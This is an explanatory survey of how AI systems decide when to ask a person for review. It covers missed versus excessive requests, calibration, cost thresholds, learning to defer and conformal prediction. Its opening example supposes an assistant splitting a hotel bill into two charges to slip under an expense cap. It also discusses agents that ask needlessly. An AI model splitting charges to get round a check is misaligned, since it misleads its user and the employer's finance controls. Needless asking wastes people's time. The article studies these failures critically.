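# When AI Systems Ask for Human Review: Measuring Missed and Excessive Requests

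## What a request for review is and how it can go wrong

In a request for review, an AI system decides to pause and hand a case or question to a person instead of acting alone. Papers also call this escalation, deferral, a query or asking for help. The person who receives the request, called the overseer, can decide the case, correct the system or supply what it lacks. If the system learns from the answers, the overseer is also its teacher.

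Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an everyday example. A user tells Claude to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense through the employer's software. The software flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know what the cap is or what other rules might apply, so it pauses and asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

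Claude could have handled this badly in two ways. It might have guessed at the cap, entered the hotel bill as two smaller charges, and got its user in trouble with the finance department. That would be a missed request, because the system acted alone when asking would have been better. Or it might have stopped at every taxi receipt to check that a taxi counts as transport. Those would be excessive requests, because the system asked when acting alone would have been better. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that, at the extreme, an agent that fails to escalate when it is wrong spreads its errors at scale, and an agent that always escalates saves nobody any work.

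A system's request rate is the share of cases (or time steps) on which it asks for review. The rate is easy to measure, but it doesn't measure whether the system asks on the right cases. Suppose 20 cases in 100 deserve a request. A system with a request rate of 20% may have picked those 20, or it may have picked 20 others, in which case it missed 20 requests and made 20 excessive ones.

Rates also vary a lot between tests. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents software and database tasks with gaps that a human can fill. On the database tasks, GPT 5.3 Codex asked 1.0 questions per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with underspecified instructions, found nearly the opposite pattern. A judge model flagged GPT-5.2 for over-clarifying in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models were the most likely to under-clarify,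 at 31%. The model versions differ, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a reason to be wary of saying that a model asks too much without naming the task.

### What a search can settle and what only a person can

The system can look up the nightly cap in a document, but no document on the shared drive is likely to record whether the user would rather pay the excess out of pocket or apply for an exception. A system can often resolve uncertainty about facts by looking them up, but it usually has to ask a person about their preferences.

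In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the example of an airline customer who wants to move to a later flight to show two ways an agent can look in the wrong place for missing information. One agent asks the customer for a ticket number that it could have looked up with its own tools. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. Li, Zhang and colleagues also classified 19,022 steps from a benchmark of simulated customer service. The missing information concerned the world in 89.1% of them and the user in 10.9%. In settings like this one, an agent that asks the user about every gap will mostly be asking the wrong source, though the proportion would be different in other settings, such as event planning.

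Their method for telling the two apart is worth following, because it turns the distinction into arithmetic. The agent samples several readings of the user's goal and, for each reading *k*, estimates the probabilities *p*ₖ of its possible next actions. Let *p̄* be the average of those distributions and *H* the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Then

*H*(*p̄*) = [*H*(*p̄*) − average of *H*(*p*ₖ)] + average of *H*(*p*ₖ).

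The bracketed term measures how much the readings disagree about what to do. The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the reading is fixed. Suppose "later" could mean later the same day or on a later date. If each reading points with certainty to a different flight, the total is one bit (the uncertainty of a coin toss), and all of it is disagreement, so the agent should ask the customer. If instead both readings leave the same two reservation numbers equally likely, the whole bit is in the last term, and a database lookup will remove it. The agent checks the disagreement first because what it should look up may depend on what the customer wants. The method catches an ambiguity only if it appears among the sampled readings, so a model that reads "later" the same way every time will compute no disagreement and book the flight.

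The line between facts and preferences is less clear than it looks in the airline case. An agent can infer some preferences from the user's past activity, and *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, separates details that can be inferred this way from "ask-only" ones, such as the circumstances of the present occasion. Some facts, meanwhile, can't be found. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a purchasing agent that lacks a specification which earlier orders may contain. Suppose there is an even chance that the records contain it, and that one search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. After one failure the chance for the next search drops to about 17%, and after two to 10%, because each failure makes it more likely that the records never contained the specification. At some point the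 agent should stop looking and ask. If it has other work to do, it may be better to ask even earlier, since the person can answer in the meantime.

A question is also worth asking only if the answer could change what the system does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests this on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers, by mixing facts that change the best plan with similarly worded facts that don't. Agents uncovered the facts that change the plan only slightly more often than the others, 39–52% of the time compared with 32–41%.

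### Stated confidence, internal signals and actual uncertainty

People use "uncertainty" for three different quantities and often confuse them. Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a system reports in words or numbers, as in "I am 90% sure this receipt is for a meal". An internal signal is a quantity someone computes from the system, such as how evenly its probability is spread over the expense categories, or how often it gives the same answer when sampled ten times. Actual uncertainty is how often the system is wrong on comparable cases. If the system puts 30 of 100 similar receipts in the wrong category, its actual uncertainty is 30%, whatever confidence it reported.

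A model's stated confidence can differ widely from internal signals of its confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with two internal signals in five small open models. The internal signals were the agreement among sampled answers and the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations. These two signals agreed moderately with each other, but stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with either (a pooled rank correlation of 0.086). When the models gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, they gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. Their choices were not always consistent with those numbers. When offered one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing, the models passed on 26.8% of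 the questions where they had stated at least 90%, although at 90% an answer is worth 0.7 points on average. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones.

Matching a model's stated confidence to its internal signals would help, but a gap between stated confidence and actual uncertainty would remain. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make this point about factual questions in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A model can learn to report faithfully that it would give the same answer again, even if that answer is wrong every time. No request policy that relies on the model's own signals will catch such a case.

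### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. A score discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

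A score can have either property without the other, as the three invented systems below illustrate. Each system is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its overseer has time to review 20.

| System | Confidence it states | Calibrated? | AUROC | Errors left after the 20 least confident cases go to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every case | Yes | 0.5 | about 16 |
| B | 95% on 80 cases (76 right), 20% on 20 cases (4 right) | Yes | 0.875 | 4 |
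| C | 99% on the 80 it gets right, 90% on the 20 it gets wrong | No | 1.0 | 0 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every case the same confidence, so the overseer would do just as well choosing 20 cases at random. System C ranks its cases perfectly, but its confidence is badly calibrated. This does no harm if the overseer reviews the 20 cases with the lowest confidence. But if the rule is to ask for review whenever confidence falls below 75%, System C never asks, and all 20 errors go through. A fixed request threshold, the probability of being right below which the system asks, needs calibration to work as intended. Discrimination limits how well any threshold can work.

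Real scores can closely resemble system A's. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), probes for one uncommon kind of error had a calibration error below 0.02, which is excellent, and an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66, which is poor. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern on 842 questions for which they had all three signals. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement among samples, largely because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, but agreement among samples was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong.

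Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and only weakly separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.71, toward the low end of the 0.70–0.85 they found in the literature for factual questions. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. If it sent the withheld answers to an overseer instead, that person would receive roughly 60 of every 100 cases, including 39 that the model had answered correctly. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the model would withhold about 28% of its correct answers.

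### Judging a request before and after the outcome

Whether those 39 requests were excessive depends on whether we judge them by what was known when they were made or by how the cases turned out.

Suppose a system has a 60% chance of getting each of ten cases right if it acts alone, a wrong action is four times as bad as a request for review, and the overseer is always right. Acting alone on all ten produces four errors on average, which is as bad as 16 requests. Asking every time takes only 10 requests, so asking is the correct choice in each case. But about six of the ten cases would have gone well without review, so an auditor who looks only at outcomes will report that most of the requests were unnecessary. The same auditor will praise a system that acted alone on one of these cases and happened to get it right.

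"Missed" and "excessive" are therefore best read as judgments of the choice given what was known beforehand. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju score language models this way. With the cost ratio above, their models should escalate whenever the accuracy for that type of case is below 75% (one minus the ratio of the cost of a request to the cost of an error). The outcome of the individual case doesn't affect the score.

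However, "known beforehand" has to refer to the system's actual uncertainty rather than what it reported, or an overconfident system would never miss a request. Measuring actual uncertainty requires choosing a set of comparable cases, and the result depends on how narrowly that set is defined. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy from how readily it escalated. The estimate averaged 80%, close to the true accuracy of 78%, so the model looked well calibrated overall. But across types of case, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments, which would lead the model to ask for review far too often on those loans and far too seldom on those comments.

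Test designers can avoid some of this problem by building cases where there is little doubt about the right choice. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each situation in which an agent should ask with a variant in which it should act without asking, so an agent that always asks fails one case in every pair.

### Origins

The idea dates back at least to the 1950s, when engineers let machines that read printed characters reject any character they could not identify well enough. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. This "reject option" grew into a field, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys. The survey separates two reasons to reject a case. One is ambiguity, where the model cannot determine the right answer from the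 features it has, and the other is novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data.

Selective prediction describes the same idea in terms of coverage, the share of cases the system handles alone, which is one minus the request rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. On a standard image-recognition test, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability at almost 60% coverage. They noted that the method needs only a coherent ranking of cases, not true probabilities.

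Little of this work deals with the reviewer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) take the reviewer into account in *Predict Responsibly*, and call their approach learning to defer. The older approach gives each rejected case a fixed penalty, while theirs uses the reviewer's expected error on that case. In their example, a model that is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment should hand those cases to the doctor, unless the doctor is even worse at them. Active learning, which Settles (2009) reviews in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, has a different aim. The learner picks cases for a human to label so that it can learn from fewer examples, and the labels are more valuable for later cases than for the present one. A system that consults a teacher while it works needs both ideas.

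### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs can bound how many errors and requests a learner will make in any environment that meets their assumptions, but a real environment may not meet them. Experiments with learning agents can show whether requests decline as the agent learns, and whether they decline too soon. Most of these experiments use environments simple enough that the experimenter knows the right action at every step. Tests of language models on recorded decisions compare confidence with accuracy directly, but the model's errors in these tests don't affect anyone.

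Benchmarks that remove information from a task can count missed requests, but their weak point is often the simulated person who answers. In *From Questions to Decisions*, 43% of human replies to an agent's incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a simulated user that the researchers had not yet adjusted to match people. Experiments on reviewers measure how well people answer, which matters because a request helps little if the answer is poor.

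Records from deployed systems involve real stakes and real overseers. Anthropic reports, for instance, that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. But such records usually lack the right answers for the cases nobody reviewed, which are the cases where missed requests would be found. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

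## The cost calculation behind a single request

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of being right if it acts alone. A wrong action costs *w* and a right one costs nothing, so acting alone costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Asking costs *r*, the price of the reviewer's time, if we assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Asking is cheaper when *r* < (1 − *p*)*w*, which rearranges to

*p* < 1 − *r*/*w*.

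The right-hand side is the request threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error is four times as bad as a review, the threshold is 75%, whether the review takes a minute or a day. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

The rule goes back to Chow (1957), who treated character recognition as a problem of statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution and described the special case above, in which all errors cost the same, all rejections cost the same smaller amount, and correct readings cost nothing. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that the system doesn't need an exact value for *p*. With a threshold of 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same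 decision, so they train classifiers to decide only which side of the threshold a case is on.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju score language models by this rule. They prove that if the model's confidence is calibrated, 1 − *r*/*w* is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost.

Hendrickx and colleagues note that rejecting a case, here by asking for human review, has to cost less than a random guess does on average. A guess between two equally likely options is wrong half the time, so a system should never ask for a review that costs more than half as much as an error.

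### A worked example, and what biased confidence costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs *w* = 4, a review costs *r* = 1, and the system's probability of being right is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 across its cases. The threshold is 0.75, so the system requests review for the half of its cases that fall below it, at a cost of 1 each. On the other half it is right 87.5% of the time on average, so errors cost 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 per case. The average cost over all cases is therefore 0.75. Always asking would cost 1 per case, and so would never asking, since the system would be wrong on a quarter of all cases.

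Suppose the system's confidence is 15 points too high on every case. It reports 75% when its true chance of being right is 60%, so it asks for review only when the true chance is below 60%. If its confidence is 15 points too low, it asks whenever the true chance is below 90%.

| Policy | Requests per 100 cases | Errors per 100 cases | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 25 | 1.00 |
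| Confidence 15 points too high | 20 | 16 | 0.84 |
| Correct confidence | 50 | 6.25 | 0.75 |
| Confidence 15 points too low | 80 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Always ask | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |

The two biased systems have the same total cost, although one makes 16 times as many errors and the other takes four times as much of the reviewer's time. Each wrongly decides whether to ask in 30 cases out of 100, missing requests if its confidence is too high and making excessive ones if it is too low. The extra cost in this example grows with the square of the bias. A bias of 5 points adds 0.01 per case, but a bias of 25 points adds 0.25, which cancels everything that asking can save.

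DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove more generally that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. The exact symmetry in the table comes from spreading the cases evenly and doesn't hold in general. If most cases were a little above the threshold, underconfidence would raise the expected cost more than overconfidence. A bias that moves no case across the threshold doesn't raise it.

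Their theorem also assumes the same bias on every case, which is optimistic given the offsetting biases they found in GPT-5-mini. Suppose confidence is 15 points too high on half the cases and 15 points too low on the other half. The request rate is then the ideal 50%, but the average cost is still 0.84.

Someone who knows which types of case have which bias can set the threshold at 90% where confidence runs 15 points high and at 60% where it runs 15 points low, which brings the cost back down to 0.75. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes this argument for classifiers in general. It shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

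### Uncertain and unequal costs

The formula needs *r* and *w*, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that practitioners usually don't know them. In the worked example, where an error costs 4, a designer who thinks it costs 2 will set the threshold at 50%. The system then never asks, and the average cost is 1.00. A designer who overestimates the cost by the same factor, at 8, will set the threshold at 87.5%. The system then asks about three quarters of its cases, and the average cost is 0.81. This gives some reason to lean toward asking when the cost of an error is in doubt. An error can cost far more than estimated, while a request never costs more than *r* if the reviewer is reliable and has time to spare.

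If the cost of an error varies unpredictably, *w* should be the average cost rather than the typical one. Suppose nine errors in ten cost 1, and the tenth costs 31. The average is 4, so the threshold is 75% when *r* = 1. Using the typical cost of 1 would give a threshold of zero.

Predictable variation is easier to handle because the threshold can change from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the case. Errors also vary in seriousness, and since misfiling a hotel bill is worse than misfiling a taxi receipt, the system should be surer before filing the hotel bill.

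A single threshold on the probability of being right is not enough when different mistakes on the same case have different costs. In a loan decision, for example, approving a bad loan might cost 10, refusing a good one 2, and a review 1. If *q* is the probability that the applicant will repay, approving costs 10(1 − *q*) on average and refusing costs 2*q*. The system should therefore approve when *q* is above 90%, refuse when it is below 50%, and ask in between. It should refuse an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying, although that decision has only a 55% chance of being right, but ask about one with an 85% chance, although approving would be right 85% of the time.

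### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers are sometimes wrong, and later experiments measure how often. If the reviewer errs at rate *e*, a request costs *r* + *ew*, and the system should ask when

*p* < 1 − *r*/*w* − *e*.

In the worked example, if the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 65% and the system requests review for 30% of its cases instead of 50%. The average cost rises from 0.75 to 0.91, which removes most of the benefit of asking. If the system ignored the reviewer's mistakes and kept the old threshold, the average cost would be 0.95. At an error rate of 25%, the threshold reaches the bottom of the range, and the system shouldn't ask at all.

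The *e* in this formula is the reviewer's error rate on the case at hand, which may be much higher than their overall error rate. Whether the overall rate is a good enough estimate depends on whether people and machines fail on the same cases. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) write in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that one reason to pair people with machines is that their errors tend to be uncorrelated, though they also describe work that challenges this assumption. A receipt that the model can't read because it is blurry may well be unreadable to the reviewer too.

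*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) includes arithmetic that applies to this problem. If one decision-maker is wrong on 20% of cases, and a second is wrong on 60% of those and 10% of the rest, then the second is also wrong on 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% of all cases.

Suppose the first is the reviewer and the second is the system. If the same two rates hold in cases where the system has an even chance of being right, the reviewer is wrong on 35% of them. A designer who uses the reviewer's overall error rate of 20% will expect a request to cost 1.8, less than the 2.0 for acting alone, but it will actually cost 2.4. The formula doesn't require the reviewer's errors to be independent of the system's, but using the reviewer's overall error rate in it comes close to assuming that they are.

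### Reviewers who run out of time

Even a reviewer who is never wrong may have limited time. The simplest fix is to cap the request rate. If the reviewer in the worked example can take only 30% of the cases, the system should send the 30% with the lowest probabilities, those below 65%. It would use the same threshold if a review cost 1.4 instead of 1, so the cap in effect adds 0.4 to the cost of a review. But a fixed cap doesn't adjust to changes in the reviewer's workload.

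*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) makes the penalty for a request depend on how many questions are already waiting for review. In each round of the model, a question may arrive, and a language model answers it with one of *K* confidence levels. The system either accepts the answer or puts the question in a queue for experts, who are always right. It incurs a penalty for each wrong answer it accepts, for each request, and for each round that each question waits. The best policy still uses a threshold of the form 1 − *r*/*w*, but *r* now includes the expected future penalty from making the queue one question longer, so the threshold falls as the queue grows.

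Their experiments use costs of 1 for an error, 0.25 for a request and 0.03 per round of waiting, with a 35% chance in each round that the experts clear one question. An error costs four times as much as a request, as in the worked example, so the threshold would be 75% without a queue. With a queue, the best policy never uses a threshold above 69%. The threshold for the last round is easy to calculate because there are no later questions to delay. A request that joins an empty queue waits about two rounds on average, which gives the 69%. Behind four others, it waits about 13 rounds, and the threshold drops to 35%. Behind seven, the threshold is 9%, so the system should accept almost any answer, including many that are more likely wrong than right.

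The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at the start. The system can estimate it only from the experts' answers, which arrive late and only for the questions it sent them. This is the selective-labels problem. Suppose the true accuracy at some level is 60%, but the first three reviewed answers are all right. A system that relied only on this record would accept every later answer at that level, receive no more labels for it, and never correct its estimate.

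KL-PBD, the algorithm Saketos and colleagues propose, avoids the trap by using pessimistic estimates of accuracy. For each level, it computes the lowest accuracy that the reviews so far don't rule out, then follows the policy that would be best if those were the true accuracies. In a run of 100,000 rounds, three correct answers out of three support a lower bound of only about 1%, while 50 out of 50 support about 76%. The system therefore requests many reviews early on and fewer as evidence accumulates.

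Regret is the extra cost of having to learn the accuracies, compared with a policy that knew them from the start. If the accuracy at every level is at least some minimum distance from the thresholds, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds *T*. In the worst case it grows roughly as √(*KT*), so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the total regret and halves the regret per round. There is also a proof that no algorithm can do much better than this in general.

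Their tests on recorded answers included a shortcut that skips the learning and treats the confidence signal as calibrated. The signal was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. On two sets of mathematics problems, the signal was informative and the shortcut was competitive with KL-PBD. On medical exam questions, accuracy barely varied with agreement until all 20 answers agreed, and even then the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. On those questions, the shortcut had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning algorithm, a less cautious version of KL-PBD.

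The available reviewers and their reliability also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows both to vary from round to round, and the system learns only whether the action it chose was right. The paper's general bound on regret grows as *T* to the power 2/3, so halving the bound per round takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for a bound that grows as the square root of *T*.

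### Learning to defer

A threshold on the system's confidence fails when the reviewer is much better at some cases than at others. Suppose the system is right on 60% of hotel bills and 60% of foreign-language receipts, while the reviewer is right on 95% of the bills and 65% of the receipts. With *w* = 4 and *r* = 1, a request is worthwhile only if the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the system's by more than *r*/*w*, or 25 percentage points. The system should therefore ask about every hotel bill, which lowers the average cost from 1.6 to 1.2, but not about foreign-language receipts, where asking would raise it from 1.6 to 2.4. No threshold can produce this policy, because the system's confidence is the same on both.

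Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, which tries to learn both sides of this comparison from examples. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) states the ideal rule for several experts when consulting them is free. The system should answer if its best answer is at least as likely to be right as the best expert is on that case, and otherwise hand the case to that expert.

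Training a system to follow this simple rule is difficult. The obvious objective is to minimize the total cost of the system's errors and its requests. Standard training methods make small adjustments to a model, guided by how those adjustments change the objective. But most small adjustments don't change any decisions, so the total cost stays the same until a decision flips and the cost jumps. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe direct minimization as intractable for most kinds of model. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the real cost.

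Minimizing a badly chosen surrogate loss can lead to the wrong decision. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues give an example in which the system chooses both an expert and whether to buy that expert extra information. Expert 1 costs 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it. Expert 2 costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without the information. But a natural-looking surrogate, which multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information, gives each expert a score of twice the square root of the product of its two costs. Expert 1 scores 0.60 and expert 2 scores 0.40, so even perfect training on this surrogate selects expert 2, which doubles the cost.

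A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the real cost to its minimum. A consistency bound limits how far the real cost can be from its minimum when the surrogate is close to its own. For one standard surrogate, with costs no greater than 1, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues prove that a system within *u* of the surrogate's minimum is within 2√*u* of the lowest possible real cost. This guarantee is fairly weak for realistic values of *u*. Getting within 0.01 of the surrogate's minimum guarantees only that the real cost is within 0.2 of the lowest possible, and guaranteeing 0.02 requires getting within 0.0001.

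Mao and colleagues point out that Bayes-consistency also assumes that training can search over every possible function, while a real model can represent only some of them. They discuss a separate property, realizable consistency, which requires training on the surrogate to find a model with zero deferral cost whenever one of the chosen kind exists. Several well-known surrogates for deferring to one expert are Bayes-consistent but lack this property.

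Consistency concerns only where training ends up, so a consistent surrogate loss can still cause problems during training. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues show that with one such loss, a case that six of eight experts get right has seven times the weight it would have in ordinary training. Cases on which most experts agree tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them at the expense of cases where the choice between acting and asking is close. A proposed fix rewards only one correct expert per case, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts and can suppress a rare specialist. The method that Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues propose scores the answers and each expert separately, and it was the only one in their comparison to beat an ordinary classifier on all three real datasets.

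Learning to defer also needs data on the experts. In tests by Bary and colleagues, which used simulated experts, the standard methods needed 8,000 labeled skin images per expert. Their own method, which uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask, needs no training of this kind and used 840. It was more accurate than all the standard methods with two of the three image models.

### Conformal prediction as a trigger

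Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The system can then act when the set has only one member and ask for human review when it has more.

The best-known early use with language models is KnowNo, a robot planner that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the planner adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right, and the probabilities it gives to the five answer letters serve as scores.

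These scores need not be calibrated. Ren and colleagues collect 400 example scenarios in which they know the right option, and record the model's score for that option in each. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method sets a cutoff that the right option reached in 341 of the 400. In a new scenario, every option that reaches the cutoff goes into the set. Suppose the cutoff is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot asks which one the person means. If they score 0.90 and 0.05, it goes ahead with the plastic one.

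The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400. The score of its right option is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 401 scores, so it has at least a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of reaching the cutoff. If the person always picks the right option when it is in the set, the robot's plan succeeds at least that often. Ren and colleagues also tighten the cutoff slightly so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular 400 scenarios they collected.

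The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the person then has to help more often. In the kitchen tests, KnowNo asked for help on 67% of tasks with Google's PaLM 2 model, while a simpler method with the same rate of successful plans asked on 81%. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, KnowNo met the target by asking on 86%. The guarantee covers only the plan. With PaLM 2, the robot chose a right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry the plan out.

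This method doesn't take the cost of a request into account. The designer picks a success rate instead of *w* and *r*, and the resulting policy may not resemble the one that minimizes cost. In theory, the method keeps the sets small on average if the model's probabilities are accurate, but that doesn't guarantee the fewest possible requests. Ren and colleagues leave minimizing requests for future work. Tolerating more errors normally reduces requests, but Bary and colleagues note that with one common scoring method it eventually leaves some sets empty. Their system sends those cases to an expert too, so requests go up again.

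The 85% is an average over all tasks. A robot that succeeds on 95% of four fifths of its tasks and on 45% of the rest would meet it. The 85% also doesn't apply separately to the tasks the robot does without help. Suppose the robot asks for help on 60 tasks out of 100, and the right option is in the set each time it asks. All 15 permitted failures can then be among the other 40 tasks, so the robot is wrong on 37.5% of the tasks where it acts alone. When an error is four times as bad as a request, the robot should have asked about many of these.

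The symmetry argument fails if new cases don't come from the same source as the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues faced one version of this problem in tasks with several steps, where what the robot does at one step changes what it faces at the next. They solved it by calibrating on whole tasks, giving each the score of its least confident correct step. That doesn't help if the robot moves to a different kitchen or gets a user who phrases things differently. The right option may then miss the cutoff much more than 15% of the time. If only a wrong option reaches the cutoff, the set has one member and the robot acts without asking. Restoring the guarantee requires new examples from the new kitchen or user, and labeling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

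## Mathematical guarantees for learners that can ask a teacher

A system that keeps encountering new kinds of cases can ask a teacher when it is unsure and collect answers as it works, whereas KnowNo relies on examples collected in advance. Theorists have proved that some learners of this kind perform almost as well as their teacher while asking less and less often, even when a single mistake may be irreparable.

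The threshold calculation for a single request is little help when mistakes are irreparable. As the harm from an error, *w*, grows, the request threshold 1 − *r*/*w* approaches 1, so the system should ask unless it is certain. A new learner is certain of almost nothing, so it would ask every time, and the proofs concern how it can safely stop doing so.

### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees try every option often enough to find out which is best. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show that this approach assumes mistakes can be undone. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). The agent can't tell which is which until it has acted, when it is too late to switch. Whatever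 rule it uses to choose, there is a version of the problem in which it ends up in Hell at least half the time.

Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent returns to the start after each attempt, or that it can get from any state to any other. They can also compare the agent with the best it could do from its current state, but then an agent stuck in Hell counts as performing perfectly, since no other action would earn it more.

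In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that meet this last standard, meaning they are sure to approach optimal behavior eventually in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They prove that, as a result, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become permanently out of reach, unless the true environment offers a way to earn nearly maximal reward forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself, which they call incapacitated.

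Doing nothing when in doubt doesn't solve the problem either. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain for a reward of 0 or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar inputs have similar rewards, and the policy works on familiar inputs. If inputs are rarely too unfamiliar, a cautious agent can expand from what it knows. But suppose it faces 1,000 inputs, all 1,000 units away from anything familiar, and the reward can change by up to 1 per unit of distance. Following the policy might earn 1 each time or lose 999 each time. Trying it once risks losing 999, and never trying it may forgo a total of 1,000. Abstaining teaches the agent nothing, so it can only find out which case it is in by taking the risk.

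A teacher removes this dilemma because a request gets the agent safely through the present case, if the teacher is competent, and shows it the right action without anyone having to try the wrong one. The agent still needs a way to decide when to ask.

### "Knows what it knows" learning

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) set out an early framework in which a learner either makes a prediction or replies "I don't know" and is then shown the right answer. With high probability, all of its predictions must be accurate, and there must be a limit on how often it can say "I don't know".

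Their simplest general method keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If all of them make the same prediction, the learner outputs that prediction. If any two disagree, the learner outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer, and removes the hypotheses that predicted something else. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the number of requests is at most the number of hypotheses minus one.

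In one example, the owner of a bar wants to predict which groups of patrons will fight. A fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. With 10 patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner asks at most 89 times. A learner that memorized the outcome for each group might have to ask about all 1,024 possible groups.

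Avoiding every mistake can require a very large number of requests for help. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) describes a learner that must recognize one secret code among all strings of *n* bits. If the learner must never be wrong, it has to say "I don't know" to every new code until the right one turns up, which with 20 bits could take about a million requests. If it is allowed one mistake, it can say "no" every time until it is corrected, and never has to ask.

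They also prove a general version of this trade-off. With a million hypotheses, a learner that is allowed no mistakes may need 999,999 requests. If it is allowed one mistake, about 1,400 are enough, and if it is allowed two, 300 are enough. When a mistake is irreparable, the learner has to make the larger number of requests or find another way to reduce it, such as knowing which mistakes are small.

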